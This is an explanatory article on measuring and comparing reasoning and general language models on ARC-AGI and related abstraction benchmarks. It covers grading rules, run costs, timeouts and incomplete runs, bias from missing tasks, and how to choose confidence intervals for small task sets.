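# How much a few dozen tasks can show when reasoning models and general models are compared on abstraction benchmarks

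## Abstraction benchmarks and the two kinds of model being compared

An abstraction benchmark is a fixed set of puzzles that require the solver to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Researchers use them to measure how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems, rather than ones whose answers they may have absorbed in training. The best known is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Its puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, only a sense of objects, small numbers and simple geometry. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that has since released two successors to the benchmark, runs a yearly contest and publishes scores for commercial models.

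These benchmarks are small, and the models that do best on them are slow and expensive to run, so many comparisons between models use only a few dozen puzzles. To judge such a comparison, a reader needs to know how many puzzles it used and what counts as solving one.

### One task from demonstration to grade

A task is one puzzle, with a few demonstrations and one or more test inputs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* has an example small enough to write out. Each grid is a rectangle of digits, and each digit stands for a colour.

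| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 1 1 / 1 1 |
| Demonstration 2 | 0 0 / 4 0 | 4 4 / 4 4 |
| Demonstration 3 | 0 0 / 6 0 | 6 6 / 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 / 0 8 | ? |

The rule is to fill the whole grid with the one colour that is not 0, so the right answer is a grid of four 8s. Even in a task this simple, a wrong rule can fit every demonstration. The coloured cell is in the left column in all three, so "spread the colour from the left column" would fit them but fail the test, where the 8 is on the right.

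Real tasks are bigger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and typically come with three demonstrations. Grading is by exact match, with no partial credit. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the public repository of task files, the solver has to choose the height and width of the output grid and get every cell right. It has two attempts at each test input, and to solve the task it must get every test input right on at least one attempt. Among the candidate tasks that ARC Prize tested on people for ARC-AGI-2, 68% had one test input and 29% had two, according to the technical paper *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

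Published scores are a little more lenient than that all-or-nothing rule. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, which sets out the 2026 contest, describes the final score as an average over test outputs, so a system that gets one of a task's two grids right receives partial credit. The foundation's leaderboard must also give partial credit, since several models score 98.5% on a set of 100 tasks, which would be impossible if each task counted only as right or wrong. Anyone who scores a subset (the tasks run, when these are fewer than the whole benchmark) should know which convention applies, because the same answers can give two different percentages.

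### The benchmarks and their sizes

| Benchmark | Published for testing | Held back | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 100 semi-private, 100 private | 2 (3 in the first contest, in 2020) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 tasks | 120 semi-private, 120 private | 2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 environments | 55 semi-private, 55 private | limited number of actions |
| ConceptARC | 160 tasks with 480 test inputs | none | 3 |
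| Bongard problems | 100 problems | none | no fixed rule |

Most headline scores come from the semi-private sets. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* says they are called semi-private because the foundation does not publish the tasks but has to send them to the model companies' servers to test the models. The companies agree to retain nothing, though the foundation concedes that some leakage over time is possible. The foundation uses the fully private sets to decide the contest, in which programs run offline.

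On ARC-AGI-1, a model's score on the 400 public evaluation tasks is a poor guide to its score on the 100 semi-private tasks. The foundation picked the semi-private tasks by hand in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1* page, and solvers have generally found the public evaluation tasks easier than the private ones. The foundation set out to fix this in ARC-AGI-2. It tested candidate tasks on 407 people and sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by about one percentage point between the three sets. At least two people solved each task in those sets within two attempts, though the average participant solved only 66% of the tasks they tried.

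In ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the model plays short turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid without being given instructions or told the goal. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) scores each level by dividing a typical human player's number of actions by the model's and squaring the result, so a model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so a model that finishes only the first three levels of a five-level game can get at most 40%. Because each game yields a fraction, statistical methods that assume a task is either solved or not solved need to be adapted. It is also unclear how the difficulty of the public games compares with that of the others, since the foundation calls them easier than the hidden games in its April 2026 paper but harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy.

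ConceptARC uses the ARC format to test whether a solver grasps particular concepts. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) chose 16 concepts, such as "count", "inside and outside" and "extend to boundary", and wrote ten tasks for each by hand. Each task has three test inputs, which makes 30 items per concept and 480 in all. They score each test input separately and allow three guesses. They built the benchmark because a solver can get one counting puzzle right without counting, so only success across many variations is good evidence that it can count. The 480 items test only 160 rules, so they are not 480 separate pieces of evidence.

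The much older Bongard problems come from a 1967 book on pattern recognition, in which the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard printed 100 of them. Each shows six drawings on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to name the rule that separates the two sides, such as large figures against small ones. Because the answer is a sentence, somebody has to decide whether the wording is close enough, which adds a source of error that ARC grids do not have.

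### Reasoning models and general models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually has a setting for how much effort to put into them. A general model answers without this reasoning phase. A hybrid model also counts as general when the phase is switched off.

Reasoning models once scored far higher than general models on ARC-AGI-1. Ordinary language models such as GPT-4, prompted directly, scored under 5%. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, reached 76% with less computation and 88% with more. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* page still separates "Base LLMs", which answer in a single shot, from "Reasoning Systems", which it plots as connected points because each model appears once per effort level.

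The distinction between reasoning and general models blurs when one model can run at several effort levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists one model at six, from "none" to "max". On the foundation's standard harness (the software that presents the tasks, keeps the model's notes between steps and collects its answers), the scores range from 17.5% to 62.7%, and the same model reaches 99.9% on a different harness. The lowest score came at the "low" setting. At "none", which makes Astra a general model by the definition above, it scored 35.2%, about twice as high. One possible reason is that the standard harness lets a model carry notes from turn to turn, so a model with no reasoning phase may still do some of its reasoning in those notes. A report that a reasoning model beat a general model is incomplete unless it gives the effort setting of each.

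### Where scores stand in December 2026

The best models now score close to the maximum on the two static ARC benchmarks. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of the foundation's own measurements up to November 20, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Ten models are tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so it can no longer be used to rank the leaders. Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, where the leading models were below 1% at its release in the spring.

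GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% depends on the harness, and so does its lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on these games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a press report on this year's contest, notes that GPT-6.2 scored 100% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, behind Fable 5.2's 81.2%. The foundation's table, whose figures match the adapter scores in Faisal's report, has GPT-6.2 ahead by 100% to 97.72%.

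The foundation announced the contest results on December 4. By Faisal's account, four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 set, and Yi-Chia Chen, entering as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the previous year's winning score as 24%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The entries are programs that run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes in detail one entry that runs on a compressed open model and scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3. Those two scores come from the public leaderboards, which used the semi-private tasks in last year's contest, so ranking them against the private-set results above would be a mistake.

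ARC-AGI-2 scores in the foundation's table go as low as 1.9%, and most smaller or cheaper models fall somewhere in the middle, where the benchmark can still show differences between models.

### Three questions for one subset

Suppose a researcher runs a model on 40 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks and it solves 24, or 60%. That score is much better evidence on some questions than on others.

The most modest question is what the model would have scored on the full benchmark of 120 tasks. With 80 tasks left to run, the full score must fall between 20% (the model fails all of them) and 87% (it solves them all). If the researcher drew the first 40 at random, the full score is very probably much closer to 60%, the model's score on those 40. Each further task narrows the range, and running all 120 removes the sampling uncertainty.

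People usually want to know a model's underlying ability, meaning how well it would do on tasks of this kind in general, including tasks nobody has written yet. The 120 tasks are only a sample of these, so running a model on all of them still leaves uncertainty about its ability. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page says that scores should differ by less than one point between the three evaluation sets. That can hold only on average, because each task is worth 0.83 of a point and a difference of two tasks exceeds the limit. In practice, the foundation accepts a new open-source entry if its public and semi-private scores are within three points of each other. A model's ability may also vary from one concept to another. When Moskvichev and colleagues ran the program that had won the 2020 ARC contest on ConceptARC, it solved 77% of the "extend to boundary" items and 23% of the "copy" items. Its overall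 score therefore depends on the mix of concepts in the test.

The order of two models depends only on the difference between their scores, so it can be clear even when both scores are imprecise, for example when one model solves every task the other solves and ten more. The order can also remain unclear when both scores are exact. Five models in the foundation's table score between 61.3% and 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2, less than one task apart. Their order is almost no evidence of which model is better, especially because the foundation runs each test once and does not average over repeated runs. A second run could well change the order.

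### Standard error, confidence interval and power

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the score that unlimited data would give. If a model solves 24 of 40 tasks drawn at random from a very large supply, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. The same model would commonly score 8 points higher or lower on a different draw of 40.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. In the example, the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 45% to 75%. If the procedure were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals it produced would contain the true value, but the researcher does not know whether any one of them does.

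Statistical power is the probability that a test of a given size will detect a real difference. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If two models have true scores of 60% and 70%, and each is given its own 40 tasks, the test will detect the gap only about 15% of the time. Giving both models the same tasks can increase the power. At 15% power, the most likely result is "no significant difference" even though the models differ by ten points, so that result is weak evidence that they perform equally well.

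## Cost, rate limits and unfinished runs

Running more tasks would give a comparison more statistical power, and this is cheap for a general model. But a full run of a reasoning model can cost thousands of dollars and take days, and some requests may never return an answer. Researchers then have to score the model on only the tasks that finished, and how far that score can be trusted depends on why the others are missing.

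### From the price of a token to the price of a run

Model providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Tokens that the model writes cost more than tokens that it reads, and reasoning counts as writing even when the provider hides it from the user. The price of a run is a product:

*cost of run = tasks × test inputs per task × attempts × calls per attempt × cost per call*

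*cost per call = tokens read × input price + tokens written × output price*

"Calls per attempt" is 1 when nothing fails, and it rises with every retry that the provider charges for.

In November 2026 OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At those prices, a call that reads 5,000 tokens and writes 50,000 would cost $2.04, with 4 cents for input and $2 for output. The 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks contain 167 test inputs, according to Land's *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). Two attempts at each input would take 334 calls and cost about $681, or $5.68 per task. If one paid call in five failed and had to be run again, the total would rise to about $852.

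If the same model skips the reasoning phase and writes only 1,000 tokens per attempt, a call costs 8 cents and the full set costs $27. A $200 budget would then cover the whole benchmark seven times, compared with only 35 tasks when reasoning is on.

Researchers cannot always fix in advance how many tokens a model will use. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from mid-2025, reports that Gemini models followed the testers' reasoning budget only loosely, while Claude models followed it more closely. Harder tasks also cost more. Land's solver, which stops early when its first candidate answers agree, cost $11.40 per task on ARC-AGI-1 and $38.99 on the harder ARC-AGI-2. A cost estimate based on a few easy tasks will therefore be too low.

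### What runs have cost since 2024

Run time was a problem with the first reasoning models before cost was. In September 2024, ARC Prize ran OpenAI's o1-preview on the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the run took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also took 30 minutes and scored 21%, compared with 21.2% for o1-preview.

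The foundation's average times per task do not add up to those totals. At 0.3 minutes per task, GPT-4o would need two hours to run 400 tasks one after another, so the harness presumably ran several at once. At 4.2 minutes per task, o1-preview would need 28 hours, which leaves 42 hours unexplained. Waiting for rate limits to reset is one possible reason.

*Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a 2025 news item on Artificial Analysis' spending, reports that running seven popular benchmarks cost $2,767 for o1 and $109 for GPT-4o, a factor of 25. The o1 model wrote 44 million tokens and GPT-4o wrote 5.5 million, so longer answers account for a factor of eight, and o1's higher prices account for most of the remaining factor of three. The news item also reports that the company spent about $5,200 on 12 reasoning models and about $2,400 on more than 80 general ones. Costs varied widely among the reasoning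 models, and the small o1-mini cost $141, not much more than GPT-4o.

The estimated cost of o3-preview, which scored 76% and 88% in late 2024, has changed twice since ARC Prize announced it. The version tested had no public price, so ARC Prize used a related model's price. The low-compute run used 33.5 million tokens on 100 tasks, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) treated it as costing less than $10,000, or under $100 per task. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to o1-pro's price of $600 per million output tokens, which brings the same run to about $20,100. The *ARC-AGI-2* paper lists that run at $200 per task and estimates the high-compute run at $20,000 per task.

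In December 2025 the foundation switched prices again, to o3-pro's $80 per million tokens. Its announcement now lists $2,680 for the low-compute run and $456,000 for the high-compute run, or about $27 and $4,560 per task. One row seems not to have been updated. It lists a low-compute run on the 400 public tasks at $66,772, which is still about $600 per million tokens. The token counts stayed the same throughout, so they are a safer basis for comparing runs than the dollar figures.

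Most commercially available models cost far less to run than o3-preview. In mid-2025, an ARC-AGI-1 task cost $4.16 with o3-pro at high effort, $0.50 with o3 at high effort and less than $0.01 with Grok 3, a general model. The next table uses the February 2026 ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, as Land reproduces it. The last two columns are calculated from the cost per task.

| System | Score | Cost per task | Cost of 120 tasks | Tasks for $100 |
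|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (high) | 33.6% | $0.23 | $28 | all 120 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra high) | 52.9% | $1.90 | $228 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (64,000 reasoning tokens) | 37.6% | $2.40 | $288 | 41 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (high) | 54.2% | $15.72 | $1,886 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement | 54.0% | $30.57 | $3,668 | 3 |
| Land's solver | 72.9% | $38.99 | $4,679 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (preview) | 45.1% | $77.16 | $9,259 | 1 |

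GPT-5.2 Pro scored 1.3 points higher than GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort and cost eight times as much. A researcher checking whether that difference was real could afford to run GPT-5.2 Pro on six tasks for the same money as GPT-5.2 on 52.

Costs also limit what researchers can learn about their own systems. Land's solver requests up to 29 candidate answers for each test input, and a full run on the public set costs about $2,400. Researchers usually find out which parts of a system matter by removing them one at a time and rerunning it. Land judged this too expensive and relied mainly on analysing the records of a single run. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026) say that their evaluation budget influenced the models' results on *ARCANA*, a benchmark of 200 grid puzzles based on analogies with everyday objects and physics. They tested their own multi-step method on 17 of the 200 tasks, once each.

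Testing the newest models has become more expensive, even though the price of reaching a given score has fallen. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied token counts by token prices for benchmarks in science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten per year, while the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because the models were bigger and reasoned at greater length. A researcher who waits a year can repeat today's test for much less, but by then there will be newer and more expensive models to compare. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimates that testing new capabilities thoroughly and on time might cost millions of dollars a year.

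### A $26,000 run under a $10,000 cap

ARC Prize's testing policy limits the cost of each semi-private evaluation run to $10,000. Yet its run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, at maximum effort with the standard harness, cost $26,098. Other settings cost more, up to $48,090 at medium effort. With the harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves, the run at maximum effort still cost $17,332.

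These runs do not fit ARC Prize's written rule. The policy links to the Astra results as an example of the foundation's methods but contains no exception for them. A note on the leaderboard page also limits the display to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, although the foundation presents the Astra scores as leaderboard results.

The cap may be out of date. A $10,000 limit already appears in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, which predates the interactive games. The first ARC-AGI-3 runs also stayed below it, at $2,200 to $8,900, according to a forum post on Elektrine. Or the foundation may have paid less than the published amount, since it calculates costs at retail prices and accepts free credits from AI companies. It gives neither explanation, so a score on its site may have come from a run that cost $10,000 or more.

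Anyone who has to keep to the $10,000 limit will end up with a partial run. Astra at maximum effort cost about $475 per game on the standard harness, so $10,000 would have covered about 21 of the 55 games in the semi-private set. Lowering the effort would not have helped. ARC Prize explains that Astra solved the games in fewer actions at higher effort, which reduced the number of calls and the total cost. On static puzzles, where the model only has to produce an answer, more effort usually costs more.

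### Rate limits, timeouts and server errors

Even a researcher with enough money may not get all the answers, because providers set rate limits, which cap the number of requests or tokens a customer can use per minute. The provider rejects requests above the limit, and the harness has to wait and try again. Under a limit of 200,000 tokens per minute, the 334 calls in the GPT-6.2 Astra example, at 55,000 tokens each, would take at least 92 minutes, however many the researcher sent at once.

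A timeout occurs when the connection closes before the model has finished. The answer is lost, and the researcher may still have to pay for the reasoning. In 2025 ARC Prize's harness used only synchronous calls, which hold a connection open until the answer is complete. These calls consistently timed out when models reasoned at length. OpenAI has since added a "background mode" for long requests, which lets a harness submit a task and collect the answer later.

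Server errors are faults on the provider's side, for example during heavy demand. Like rate limits, they mostly cause delays. They affect easy and hard tasks about equally, and a later retry usually works. Timeouts distort the score much more because they remove the tasks on which the model reasons longest. A retry will often run just as long and fail again.

In Land's run on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded, so the solver made more than six calls for each answer it got. Land attributes the failures to rate limits, timeouts and server errors but does not say how many each caused.

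The same solver cost $19.69 per task in that run and $38.99 when ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private set. Land thinks failed and repeated calls caused most of the difference, which is plausible but uncertain because the logs of the semi-private run are not public. The privacy mode for that run also disabled the tools the solver normally uses to test its code, which changed both its costs and its abilities. The solver scored about three points lower on the semi-private set than on the public set, and Land lists the failures as one possible reason.

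### The unfinished o3 and o4-mini runs

In April 2025, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newly released o3 and o4-mini at three effort levels. At the high setting, most requests timed out or failed to return an answer. ARC Prize kept these runs off its leaderboard but published the partial figures in *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). On the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, o3 at high effort returned 37 answers and got 82% of them right.

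Those 37 tasks contain about 30 correct answers. If o3 would have failed all 63 missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 30%. If it would have solved them all, the score would be 93%. These are worst-case bounds, and they require no assumption about the missing tasks. With *n* tasks in the set, *r* returned and a share *p* of those correct, they are:

*lower bound = rp / n*

*upper bound = (rp + n − r) / n*

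The gap between the bounds always equals the share of tasks that are missing, here 63 points. The table shows the same calculation for all four partial runs at high effort and the complete scores ARC Prize published later.

| Model and benchmark | Returned | Correct among returned | Worst-case bounds | Later complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 37 of 100 | 82% | 30% to 93% | 60.8% |
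| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-1 | 29 of 100 | 89% | 26% to 97% | 58.7% |
| o3, ARC-AGI-2 | 15 of 120 | 6% | 1% to 88% | 6.5% |
| o4-mini, ARC-AGI-2 | 11 of 120 | 18% | 2% to 92% | 6.1% |

On ARC-AGI-1, the partial scores were 21 points too high for o3 and 30 points too high for o4-mini. Money was probably not the main obstacle to a complete run, because testing o3 on all 100 tasks cost about $50 at the later price of 50 cents per task.

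The missing tasks were harder than the rest. ARC Prize found that the answers that came back first were more often correct, and that models at lower effort tended to fail the tasks that never came back. The size of the resulting error follows from a simple formula:

*bias = share missing × (accuracy on returned tasks − accuracy on missing tasks)*

If o3 performed equally well on the 37 tasks in both runs, it must have solved about 48% of the other 63 in the complete run. The bias is then 0.63 × (82 − 48), or about 21 points. The same calculation gives o4-mini about 46% on its missing tasks.

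This error does not shrink as the benchmark grows. A run that returned 370 of 1,000 tasks in the same way would be just as far off, and its small standard error would make the wrong number look precise. Even with 37 tasks, a 95% confidence interval that treats them as a random sample runs from about 67% to 91%. That excludes the complete score of 60.8%, which the worst-case bounds do contain.

The partial results also ranked the two models in the opposite order from the complete runs. On the returned tasks, o4-mini led o3 by seven points on ARC-AGI-1 and by twelve on ARC-AGI-2, but in the complete runs o3 was slightly ahead on both. The two models had returned different numbers of tasks, so each partial percentage described a different set of puzzles. The complete scores are too close to establish which model is better.

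ARC Prize warned at the time that the partial scores were unrepresentative and at best an upper limit on what the models could do. Three of the four scores later fell. The fourth, o3's 6% on ARC-AGI-2, rose to 6.5%, which is unsurprising because it rested on about one solved task. Counting every missing task as correct is the only way to get a guaranteed upper limit for the set.

Leaving out missing answers or counting them as wrong can make a comparison between effort levels misleading. Leaving them out gives o3 a score of 82% with high effort, far above its 53% with medium effort. Counting them as wrong gives it 30%, below even its 41% with low effort. Its complete score with high effort is 60.8%, a modest gain over medium.

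ARC Prize counts missing answers as wrong on its leaderboard. This prevents a model from gaining by skipping hard tasks, but it penalises reasoning models in particular, since general models answer quickly and rarely time out. The effect is small when few tasks are missing. At medium effort, o3 returned answers to 93 of the 100 tasks, so its published score of 53% could have been at most 60% if it had answered them all.

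Worst-case bounds are often too wide to separate two reasoning models, but they can show which of two models is ahead when the gap is large. The lower bound for o3 at high effort was 30%, while Grok 3, a general model, scored 5.5% on the same 100 tasks. So o3 would have scored higher even if it had failed every task it did not return. The unfinished run does not show whether o3 did better at high effort than at medium, because every score o3 could have had at medium falls within the high-effort range of 30% to 93%.

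A researcher can introduce the same bias even when no request fails. Suppose someone starts all 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at once and stops when the budget runs out, with 40 finished. Those 40 will tend to be the tasks that needed the least reasoning, so the score will probably be too high. Choosing 40 tasks at random before the run and waiting for all of them to finish avoids this, but the budget has to cover the slowest tasks, which are also likely to be the most expensive.

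## The uncertainty in one model's score

Suppose a researcher draws 30 tasks at random and waits for the model to answer them all. The model solves 15, or 50%. Another 30 tasks of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different score. The uncertainty this creates is called task-sampling error. Its size depends on the number of tasks and the model's success rate, so anyone can estimate it from a published score.

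### The standard error of a proportion

Count a solved task as 1 and a failed task as 0, and let *p* be the share of all tasks of this kind that the model would solve. The variance of one randomly drawn result, meaning its average squared distance from *p*, is

*p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)*

The first term comes from solved tasks, which lie 1 − *p* above the average, and the second from failed tasks, which lie *p* below it. The variances of independent results add up, so the number solved out of *n* tasks has variance *np(1 − p)*. Dividing that number by *n* to get a score divides the variance by *n*². The standard error is the square root of the result:

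*standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

The tasks do not have to be equally hard, because each task drawn at random from a large supply has the same probability *p* of being one the model solves.

If a model solves 15 of 30 tasks, the standard error of its score is √(0.25 / 30), or 9.1 percentage points. With 30 tasks, the standard error is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%, falling to 5.5 points at 90%. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, so a score of 50% on 120 tasks still has a standard error of 4.6 points.

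Researchers don't know *p*, so they use the measured score instead. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language model tests, Miller (2024) recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, together with the number of questions. The 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which the average of many independent results approximately follows (the central limit theorem). For 15 correct answers out of 30, the interval runs from 32% to 68%.

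### Where the ±1.96 interval breaks down

If the model solves none of the 30 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the Wald interval runs from 0% to 0%. This interval is too narrow, because a model that solves 5% of such tasks would fail all 30 about 21% of the time. The interval also has zero width when the model solves all 30 tasks.

When a model solves almost all or almost none of the tasks, the interval includes impossible scores. For 29 of 30 tasks solved, it runs from 90% to 103%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) states that one limit falls outside the possible range whenever the share of tasks solved, or the share failed, is above zero but below 1 / (1 + *n* / 1.96²), where *n* is the number of tasks. With 14 or more tasks, this happens when the model solves or fails one, two or three of them.

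Both faults arise because the formula estimates the spread from the measured score. A model that happens to score unusually close to 0% or 100% therefore also gets an interval that is too short. If a model's true rate is 95%, the Wald interval from 30 tasks contains that rate only about 78% of the time. Most of the misses occur when the model solves all 30 tasks.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta-posterior intervals

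The Wilson interval contains every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score, with the standard error calculated from that value of *p* instead of from the score. Write *x* for the number of tasks solved, *s* = *x*/*n* for the score and *z* for 1.96. The interval is then the set of all *p* for which

*(s − p)² ≤ z²p(1 − p) / n*

Solving this quadratic gives

*centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)*

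*half-width = z√(ns(1 − s) + z²/4) / (n + z²)*

Since *z*² is about 3.84, the centre of the 95% Wilson interval is the score the model would have if it had attempted about four more tasks and solved half of them. The interval is therefore pulled towards 50%, and it always stays between 0% and 100%. The Agresti-Coull interval is a shortcut that adds two solved and two failed tasks to the results and then applies the Wald formula.

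The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the value of *p* at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of solving *x* tasks or more. Its upper limit is the value at which it would have a 2.5% chance of solving *x* or fewer. Both can be read from the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range 0 to 1 that spreadsheets and statistics packages include. With *B(q; a, b)* for the point below which a share *q* of the Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution lies, the limits are

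*lower = B(0.025; x, n − x + 1)*

*upper = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)*

The lower limit is 0 when the model solves nothing, and the upper limit is 1 when it solves everything. The method guarantees that at least 95% of such intervals contain the true value, but the intervals are usually wider than they need to be.

The third method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, an assumption about *p* before any data, and the usual choice is to treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *x* successes in *n* tasks, the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x* + 1), and its middle 95% is the interval:

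*lower = B(0.025; x + 1, n − x + 1)*

*upper = B(0.975; x + 1, n − x + 1)*

Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that *p* lies in this range. An ordinary confidence interval does not support that statement, though readers often interpret it that way.

| Interval | 0 of 30 solved | 15 of 30 solved | 29 of 30 solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 32.1% to 67.9% | 90.2% to 103.1% |
| Wilson | 0% to 11.4% | 33.2% to 66.8% | 83.3% to 99.4% |
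| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 11.6% | 31.3% to 68.7% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
| Beta posterior | 0.1% to 11.2% | 33.1% to 66.9% | 83.3% to 99.2% |

The last three methods never differ by more than two points in these examples. Choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the Wald interval when the score is near 0% or 100%.

### Wilson intervals for 20 to 400 tasks

The next table gives 95% Wilson intervals, rounded to whole percentages. Intervals for unlisted scores follow by symmetry. For example, subtracting the endpoints of the interval for a score of 10% from 100 gives the interval for a score of 90%.

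| Tasks | Score 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–16 | 3–30 | 15–52 | 30–70 | 58–92 | 84–100 |
| 30 | 0–11 | 3–26 | 17–48 | 33–67 | 63–90 | 89–100 |
| 50 | 0–7 | 4–21 | 19–44 | 37–63 | 67–89 | 93–100 |
| 100 | 0–4 | 6–17 | 22–40 | 40–60 | 71–87 | 96–100 |
| 400 | 0–1 | 7–13 | 26–35 | 45–55 | 76–84 | 99–100 |

A model that scores 50% on 30 tasks could have a true solve rate anywhere from about a third to two thirds on such tasks. The range is still wide with the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. At high effort, o3 eventually scored 60.8% on them, which gives an interval from 51% to 70% for the share of such tasks it would solve.

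Researchers can also choose the precision they need and calculate how many tasks it requires. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives sample sizes for Agresti-Coull intervals. At a true rate of 80%, an interval of ±10 points requires 61 cases, ±5 points requires 245, and ±2.5 points requires 983. Higher rates require fewer cases, and at 95% an interval of ±5 points requires 93. The 120 public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 are therefore enough to measure a model that solves 95% of tasks to within five points, but not one that solves 80%.

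### How often the intervals contain the true value

Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data, where the true rate is known. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They then calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and counted how many contained the true rate. They repeated the experiment five times.

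At 100 questions, the Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of the intended 95%, and it fell further short on smaller sets. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also contained the true rate too rarely. The Wilson and Beta-posterior intervals stayed close to their stated coverage at every size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single model's score.

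The simulation favoured the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried rates clustered around the middle or towards one end. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small sets, but this error shrank quickly with more data. The Wilson interval uses no prior, so the simulation could not favour it in this way.

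Later simulations support using the Wilson interval. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated twelve pass rates from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small random subsets from real benchmark results and checked whether each interval contained the score on the full data.

| Tasks | Wald, simulated | Wilson, simulated | Wald, real results | Wilson, real results |
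|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 95.6% | 84.9% | 96.1% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 95.9% | 90.7% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 92.9% | 95.8% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 96.0% | 94.0% | 96.1% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 94.6% | 94.9% | 96.2% |

The simulated figures for the Wald interval are worse partly because seven of the twelve pass rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. Anglin also found that coverage depended on the score. With fewer than 50 cases, Wald coverage was often around 92.5% when the true rate was between 50% and 70%, but at higher rates it was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Adding just a case or two could also make coverage drop sharply.

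Miller's advice to use the standard formula conflicts less with this evidence than the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper suggests. Miller justifies the formula for tests with "a large number of questions", and his examples have between 164 and 9,622. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for tests with thousands of questions but decline to name an exact cutoff, which they say depends on the circumstances.

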